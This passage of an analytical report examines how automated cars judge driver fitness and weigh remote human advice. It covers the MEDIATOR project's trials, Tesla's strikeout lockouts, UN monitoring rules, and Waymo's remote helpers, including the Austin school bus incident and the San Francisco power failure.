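The system detected distraction with a two-second buffer that drained while the driver looked away and refilled when she looked back. If it refilled as fast as it drained, she would empty it by looking away for 1.5 seconds, back for 0.5 and away again for 1.2. If she kept looking away, the system gave stronger warnings and finally made an emergency switch to automation.

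Fatigue detection was less automatic. Software estimated sleepiness from heart-rate data every five minutes and participants rated their own sleepiness, but an experimenter in the back seat triggered the warnings by hand. The trial therefore tested how people respond to fatigue warnings more than whether a car can decide when to give them.

People preferred handovers that came with an explanation and understood them better. With the full interface, they felt more aware of how long they had until their duties changed. However, they were no better at identifying what they had to do in each mode. They made more mistakes about Driver Standby and Time to Sleep than about manual driving, so a driver can be wide awake but unprepared because she has misunderstood her role.

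The technical test came closest to the system the project had planned, because the automation, driver monitoring and decision logic all worked in real time. The drivers rated the system fairly positively and its overall reliability was good, but the distraction warning was too sensitive. Fiorentino and colleagues call the study exploratory because it had only seven participants, all professionals.

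### Measured effects and projected benefits

The clearest safety result comes from the interface comparison, where people spent less time distracted with the full interface and their longest spells of distraction were shorter. CORDIS reports a possible reduction in distraction of up to 40%. The on-road comparison used data from 27 people during about seven minutes of city driving, when the researchers encouraged them to work on a touchscreen puzzle. The simpler interface gave no distraction warnings, so the difference may be due largely to the warnings and is not evidence that comparing the driver with the automation improved anyone's safety.

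The two interfaces gave the same results for fatigue. Alerts before a handover somewhat reduced fatigue caused by the task, but not fatigue caused by lack of sleep, as expected from the distinction in the driver-monitoring guidelines.

The crash figures are projections. CORDIS states that MEDIATOR could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019 and 13,012 in 2020, assuming it was 50% effective. These figures scale with that assumption, so at 10% effectiveness they would be about 3,500 and 2,600.

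CORDIS cites estimates that distraction plays a role in 5 to 25% of crashes in Europe. If a 40% cut in distraction prevented 40% of those crashes, total crashes would fall by 2 to 10%. This calculation is optimistic because it applies the best result to every driver and assumes that crashes fall in proportion to distraction.

### Fitness now and reliability over time

MEDIATOR assessed the driver's current state and how it was likely to change over the next few minutes, but the project planned to use more than this. *Overview of MEDIATOR recommendations legal and regulatory aspects* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective as a "self-learning" support system, and MEDIATOR's requirements call for decisions that use information about past situations and consider the driver's general competence.

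The prototypes were simpler. In the technical test, cameras detected fatigue and distraction, a table of situations supplied the estimate of comfort, and the decision logic was deliberately simplified. The system could adjust a handover while it was happening, but neither the description of this test nor the project's final summary includes a component that scores a handover and uses the score in later decisions, such as how far to trust the driver.

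If two drivers are both awake and watching the road, a system that checks only fatigue, distraction and comfort will rate them the same, even if one has driven well after 38 of 40 handovers and the other after only 28. A record of past handovers would distinguish them, but it would not show that the better driver is asleep today, so a car needs both kinds of information.

Combining them can change the decision. In the roadworks example, the woman had a 0.84 probability of being ready in time. If she drives well after 95% of the handovers for which she is ready, the probability of a good outcome is 0.84 × 0.95, or 0.80. This is below the 0.83 needed for a handover, so the car should stop.

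The car could also use her history to correct its forecasts. Suppose it has predicted four times that she would need 10 seconds to get ready, and she has needed 14 on average. If the car gives these four handovers the same weight as its general model, it should add 20% to the model's forecast. At the roadworks, this would raise the estimate from 50 to 60 seconds, which is more than the 58 available even if the car slows down.

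The researchers already had some of the data for such a correction. In the technical test, they measured each driver's takeover times over repeated drives on the same route and used them to evaluate the system. To learn from these times, the system would also have needed a score for how well each person drove after taking over, adjusted for traffic and the time available.

A car in everyday use would have to recognise who is driving, since families share cars and one person's mistakes should not count against another. It would also have to keep records, which raises a privacy problem. Ahlström and colleagues recommend deleting video continuously and keeping it only as long as needed to detect impairment. A car could follow this advice by scoring each handover immediately and storing only the score and a short description of the conditions, but the driver could not use the video to contest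 a bad score.

If a system's fatigue detector were wrong about people with unusual heart rates, for example, the system could keep refusing to let them drive. Like any car that stops relying on its user, it would get no evidence to correct the error.

### When the driver disagrees

A driver may want to take the wheel when the system rates the automation as fitter to drive, or refuse to give it up when the system estimates that she is tired. The project treated negotiating these conflicts as one of the main challenges in designing its interface. Its requirements include respecting the driver's preferences without compromising safety.

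That promise is hard to keep literally. In the four-option example, driving on along a clear road carries an expected loss of only 0.1, while handing over carries 0.2 even if the driver is certainly ready. A system that only minimised this loss would refuse every driver who simply felt like driving. If taking the wheel is worth 0.5 to the driver, the car should hand over when the probability that she is ready is above about 0.92. Whoever chooses that 0.5 is judging how much a person's freedom to drive should count against a small added risk.

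In one of MEDIATOR's ten test cases, a driver asks for control, and the system confirms that she is fit and guides her through the handover. No separate case covers a driver who asks for control and fails the check. Latoškinas, a student at Delft, used reinforcement learning to study how a system should respond when a driver asks for a different level of automation, but deciding what to do when an unfit driver insists on taking control involves law and ethics as well as optimisation.

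The on-road trials did not test the hardest version of this conflict, in which a tired person's own car refuses to let her drive home. Near the end of the Swedish route, the car left Time to Sleep mode, and the interface told participants who were too tired that they should take a break. The experimenter then asked them to continue anyway, which was safe because somebody else was driving.

Such conflicts may be common. In interviews after the drives, 23 participants said it was hard to leave control entirely to the vehicle. CORDIS also lists a 2022 publication by Kim, van Grondelle and colleagues on how people and interfaces can negotiate disagreements.

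A disagreement can also be evidence of how well the system judges the driver. If she often insists on taking over after the system has judged her unfit, and then drives well, its threshold is probably too strict for her. If she drifts out of her lane, its judgment was probably right. Without a record of earlier handovers, the same disagreement would recur on every trip.

### Legal recommendations and later systems

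The project ended with 18 recommendations for regulators and standards bodies: eight on driver monitoring, three on interfaces, three on vehicle automation and four on validation tests. They include common features and test criteria for driver monitoring, trials in several laboratories, AI that preserves privacy, harmonised European rules and large-scale vehicle testing. Fiorentino and colleagues also recommend more sensitive warning systems, although drivers in the technical test found that a warning can be too sensitive. Common test criteria would help with this problem if they covered false alarms as well as missed cases.

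Regulators had already required part of the necessary equipment. The European Commission's *Road Safety Thematic Report Driver Distraction 2022* (2022) notes that EU type-approval rules require all vehicle categories to have systems that detect drowsiness and distraction. These systems can help a car estimate the driver's present state, but they don't compare her with the automation or record her handovers.

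MEDIATOR's final summary describes roadmaps for industry to use the project's results, not a finished product. Research on mediating systems has continued elsewhere. *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for Level 2 cars in which a language model mediates between driver and automation. One AI agent interprets what is happening inside and outside the car. Another looks up traffic rules, vehicle limits and the driver's preferences, then suggests an action, such as a different driving mode or a larger gap to the car in front.

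MILD leaves authority with the driver and never steers or brakes. Wang and colleagues trained it to prefer suggestions that pass automatic checks for evidence and rule violations. On three sets of recorded data, it interpreted scenes more accurately than the systems they compared it with, and people rated its suggestions and explanations higher. No driver could respond to its suggestions in these tests, so the tests don't show whether MILD would improve a handover. MILD uses a profile of each driver, with details such as risk tolerance and experience. Engineers could add a record of how the driver's earlier handovers went.

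## Experience with deployed cars and remote helpers

Cars on public roads already assess people, though more simply than the MEDIATOR prototypes did. Some privately owned cars disable an automated feature for drivers who keep ignoring warnings, and driverless taxis contact remote helpers when their software can't interpret something with confidence.

### When a driver ignores the warnings

A driver using a Level 2 system has to supervise it, so the car needs to check that she does. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that oversees international vehicle rules, sets minimum requirements for these checks. The car has to monitor both her hands and her eyes. The table gives the latest time each step may begin after the car detects a lapse at speeds above 10 km/h.

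| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds, or 10 if she is watching the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning with sound or vibration | 15 seconds, or 20 | 8 seconds |
| Alert telling her to take control | Not specified | 13 seconds |
| Car starts to respond as if she were unavailable | 25 seconds, or 30 | 18 seconds |

In the last step, the car stops itself. At 90 km/h, it can travel 450 metres after the driver looks away before this response begins.

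At Level 3 the driver is allowed to look away from the road, so the car has to check whether she responds to a takeover request. If she doesn't, UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

A driver can also lose the use of the system after repeated lapses. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to disable a Level 2 system until the car is next started if prolonged inattention has triggered the last step more than once. Tesla's penalties last longer. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings loses the self-driving features for the rest of the trip. If she still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

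Tesla calls such a loss a "strikeout". It suspends the features for a week after three strikeouts, but forgives a strikeout after 3.5 days without another. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reported that the forgiveness period had been seven days, and that Tesla allows five strikeouts instead of three in cars with a cabin camera.

### A lockout as a trust score

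A count of strikeouts is a crude form of artificial trust. It rises with each lapse and falls with time, and the car behaves differently once it passes a threshold. But it records only failures, not how long the driver paid attention between them. Suppose two drivers are equally attentive, and each gets one strikeout for every eight hours of automated driving. One uses the system for an hour a day, so her strikeouts are eight days apart and Tesla forgives each before the next. The other uses it for four hours a day, and her access is suspended four days after her first strikeout.

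The system also counts strikeouts per car, including those by "another driver of your vehicle," so a careful parent can be suspended from using the feature because of a careless teenager.

The car measures its driver's attention, and only indirectly. The Model S in the manual detects hands from slight resistance at the steering wheel, but it also accepts a button press on the wheel, which a driver can do while looking at a phone. Tesla's manual for the Model Y describes a cabin camera that monitors attentiveness, which partly addresses this weakness. Under Regulation 171, a glance at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must require a longer glance when the situation calls for it and must address repeated short glances. Many drivers in the Iowa simulator experiment needed much longer than one glance to settle back into watching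 the road. UNECE acknowledges that these monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", as when someone stares at the road while thinking about work. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would strengthen the monitoring and the warnings.

Tesla doesn't count it as improper use when a driver takes over on her own initiative, so she isn't penalized for steering out of a wrongly detected lane. A more ambitious score could mistakenly count that takeover against her.

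When the car's trust in its supervisor falls too low, though, a lockout makes her do all the driving. This is reasonable if she was bored, because driving manually forces her to pay attention, but a driver who was falling asleep is no safer without the automation. The count estimates how well she supervises, and the car has no comparable estimate of how well she would drive.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

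Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs Level 4 cars that can send help requests to remote helpers. *Fleet response*, the company's 2024 explanation, gives an example very close to the roadworks in this report. A car encounters an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a helper a question about which lane the cones are meant to close.

The helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. The car and the helper communicate mostly through questions and answers. A helper can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a suggested path. The car keeps control throughout and continues to use its own sensors while it waits for a reply.

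Waymo says its cars may reject a remote helper's answer. Its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. According to the letter, the cars request help as an extra precaution even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

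Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for February 2026. About 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The median one-way transmission delay was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A complete answer takes longer, "a matter of seconds" on average, because the helper has to look at the scene and decide. About half of the helpers work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies.

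Waymo also estimates how reliable its helpers are. It certifies them separately for each type of request, and the system sends a request only to a helper certified for that type. Supervisors measure correctness and handling time, and review a sample of cases. Certification is closer to artificial trust than a strike count is, because it depends on the task. But a helper is either certified or not, and the letter describes no way for a car to give one certified helper's answer more weight than another's.

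According to the letter, a mistake leads to "instant decertification", followed by retraining. Suppose a helper answers 100 requests per shift and makes one mistake per 1,000. If supervisors caught every mistake, this helper would lose the certificate about every ten shifts. The policy is therefore practical only if mistakes are much rarer or most go unnoticed. Most could go unnoticed when supervisors review only a sample.

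### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car sent a helper a simple question, received a wrong answer and acted on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no central barrier, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

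The Waymo car, travelling east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a help request that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. A helper in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

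The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not determined the probable cause. The account doesn't explain why the helper answered "No", what the helper was looking at, or how the car weighed the answer against what its own sensors detected. It also doesn't establish whether the passing traffic influenced the helper or the car. A Reuters report by Shepardson (2026), *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, states that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The final report does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026.

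### How much weight the answer deserved

The car had stopped, which suggests that its own evidence indicated a bus with active signals. How far a helper's "No" should have lowered the car's confidence depends on how high that confidence was and how often helpers are wrong. Neither number is public, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind one whose signals are off. The car should then pass only if the probability of active signals is below about 1%. Suppose also that the helper gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active after the helper answers "No".

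| Car's probability of active signals before asking | Probability after "No" from a helper who errs 2% of the time | Error rate below which the car should go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 0.11% |

If the car had been 90% sure that moving was unsafe, it should have stayed even though the helper was right 49 times out of 50. Moving would have been justified only if the helper made fewer than about one mistake in 900 answers. The Off-Switch Game has the same kind of threshold for deferring, but the threshold here is stricter because moving when it is unsafe is much worse than staying when it is safe to move.

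The car could also have waited for the stop arms to fold in, or asked a second helper, with little delay. It was already stopped where the law required, and a bus picking up children soon drives on. In the 90% case, a second independent "No" would have cut the probability of active signals to 0.4%, low enough to go. But two helpers watching the same unclear video would tend to make the same mistake, so a second "No" may lower the probability much less than this.

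Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the helper answered, but this was weak evidence that the bus's signals were off, because drivers often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million such violations in a year. If the traffic misled both the car and the helper, the helper's answer was not an independent check.

The car's ability to reject advice may not have helped much either. A car can check a path drawn by a helper for cyclists and other obstacles, but it asks what something is because its own classification is uncertain, so it may have little to check the answer against. Waymo's example of the cyclist is therefore good evidence that the car can reject a path that would cause a collision, but not that it can reject a false statement about a bus. The way past the bus was physically clear, so a collision check alone would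 have found nothing wrong.

### The power failure in San Francisco

The Austin car relied on a helper too readily, but three weeks earlier, on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars in San Francisco waited for answers they may not have needed. A power failure had affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's taxi service.

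Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, a car asks a helper to confirm that it may go and waits for the reply, which normally comes quickly. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble during the first hours, but at about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm it suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

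The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so some of the cars weren't waiting for a helper. As far as Waymo knows, police officers or other emergency staff moved two cars themselves.

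An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 70 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute, and ordinary requests take up half of this. During a power failure, 400 cars each reach a junction with dead traffic lights after every two minutes of driving, and ask for confirmation each time. At first they send 200 requests a minute, and the helpers have time for only 70 of them. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but each car then waits about 3.7 minutes at every such junction. If the cars asked at only one of these junctions in three, they would send about 67 requests a minute, and most of the queue would disappear.

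In an estimate of artificial trust, a late answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. The probability that a helper responds in time depends on how many other cars are asking, which is unrelated to the helper's skill. A car that learned this probability on quiet days would overestimate it during a power failure, when hundreds of cars become uncertain at once. The car would need to include the length of the queue in its estimate. Each needless request also delays the answer to a car that needs one.

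Waymo's remedies aim more at reducing requests than at adding helpers. An alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as having no power so that cars there need to ask less often. One human judgement then applies to hundreds of cars, so a wrong one would affect them all. The people who mark regions therefore need to be more reliable than those who answer for a single junction.

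The filing also qualifies Waymo's claim that its cars resolve most requests alone, which may well be true on an ordinary day. At some dark junctions, the cars depended on an answer to their request. Waymo says its software's ability to recognise a dark signal worked in the vast majority of cases, but it did not get these cars moving.

### Advice or driving

Waymo maintains that its helpers give advice and do not drive. Koopman disputes this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving task, even without touching the controls. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that the helper's information is just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help might count as a Level 2 vehicle for a few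 tens of seconds.

The comparison with Level 2 is imperfect because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and intervene without being asked, whereas Waymo's helpers answer one question and move on to another car. SAE International's definitions also treat remote assistance as separate from driving. But Koopman's main point is that what matters is the safety of the car and helper together, which doesn't depend on whether the system is called Level 2. In Austin, the car remained in control as Waymo defines it, and it passed the bus after a person gave it a wrong answer.

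An inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey raised a similar concern. In February 2026 he wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles, and in March his office published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, but assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report considers those assurances doubtful after the Austin incident. Tesla's helpers, unusually, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

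The report criticises Waymo for using helpers abroad who need a driving licence from their own country but not an American one. This worry is reasonable for questions about traffic law where the cars drive, such as the rules for school buses. Waymo answers that it trains these helpers in local road rules and retrains everyone every six months. The helper in the Austin case was in Michigan, so that case doesn't settle the argument.

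Markey's staff also object to transmission delays, which ranged from an average of about 100 milliseconds to at least 300 across the companies. They cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay matters much less when the car is stationary and a helper is answering a question, which takes seconds. The scene can change in those seconds, so the total time to get an answer measures the risk better than the transmission delay does. In Austin, the stop arms were still out when the car passed them, so a slow connection alone is unlikely to explain what happened unless the helper was looking at video from before the bus extended them.

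Waymo also cites its overall safety results. In its letter, it reports that over the first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure covers the cars and their helpers together, as Koopman wants, and is evidence that the combination usually works. But a low overall crash rate doesn't rule out poor performance in rare situations. Encounters with school buses make up a small part of those miles, and passing a bus illegally seldom causes a crash.

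In its own reply to Markey, Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described a safeguard against late answers. If no helper responds, its trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. This makes the trucks less dependent on a helper's speed, but it does not address answers that are prompt but wrong.

Koopman also proposes that regulators adopt something like the penalty points for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force an automated fleet to stop operating or to avoid certain conditions. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Shepardson reports that the company refused. By then, Waymo's software had passed at least 19 stopped buses in Austin without any automatic consequence like the one for Tesla drivers, who can lose a feature for a week after three lapses in attention.

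### The missing denominator

Incident reports can show that a type of failure is possible and how it unfolds. In the Austin case, a car stopped correctly, sent a sensible query and still broke the law because of the answer it received. Before January 2026, an engineer could have doubted that this would happen on a public road.

They cannot show how common such failures are. Ten wrong answers in 1,000 requests would be an error rate of 1%, about nine times the highest rate that would justify moving in the 90% example, while ten in a million would be 0.001%, well below that limit. In its letter, Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. Its staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on that frequency. If all 70 helpers worked without pause and each answer took 30 seconds, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 for every ride.

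Even the count of failures is incomplete. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car. When NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened its first investigation in October 2025, it judged that similar incidents had very likely already happened. It is also unclear from the known cases how often a helper was involved. Waymo blamed a software fault for the earlier cases and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct it.

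The regulator has since questioned whether this worked. It opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

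To estimate how far to trust its helpers, a car would need data on how often they are right when they disagree with it, as well as their overall error rate. Suppose the helpers answer 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no requests correctly, and the car's own best guess is right in 970.

| | Car right | Car wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helper right | 955 | 25 |
| Helper wrong | 15 | 5 |

The helpers' success rate is 98%, but in the 40 cases where they disagree with the car, they are right only 25 times, or 63%. If the car always deferred to them in those cases, it would avoid 25 mistakes but make 15 that it would not have made alone. Whether deferring is worthwhile depends on how serious those 15 are compared with the 25. None of the companies in Markey's inquiry has published such a table or said how often its vehicles overrule a helper.

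Waymo probably has much of the data needed to measure how reliable its remote helpers are. Its cars request help even when their confidence is high, and they often resolve the question before the answer arrives. If Waymo keeps these late answers, it can test helpers without risk by comparing the answers with what the car later found. A car could test its user in a similar way, by asking questions it has already resolved. The late answers would mostly cover easy cases, however, and a helper who does well on them may still do badly when the car's confidence is low.

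Publishing the number of requests would be useful, but someone would also need to judge whether the help was needed and correct in each case. In its San Francisco filing, Waymo argues that only an expert reviewing each stop can determine whether the car needed assistance to move on.
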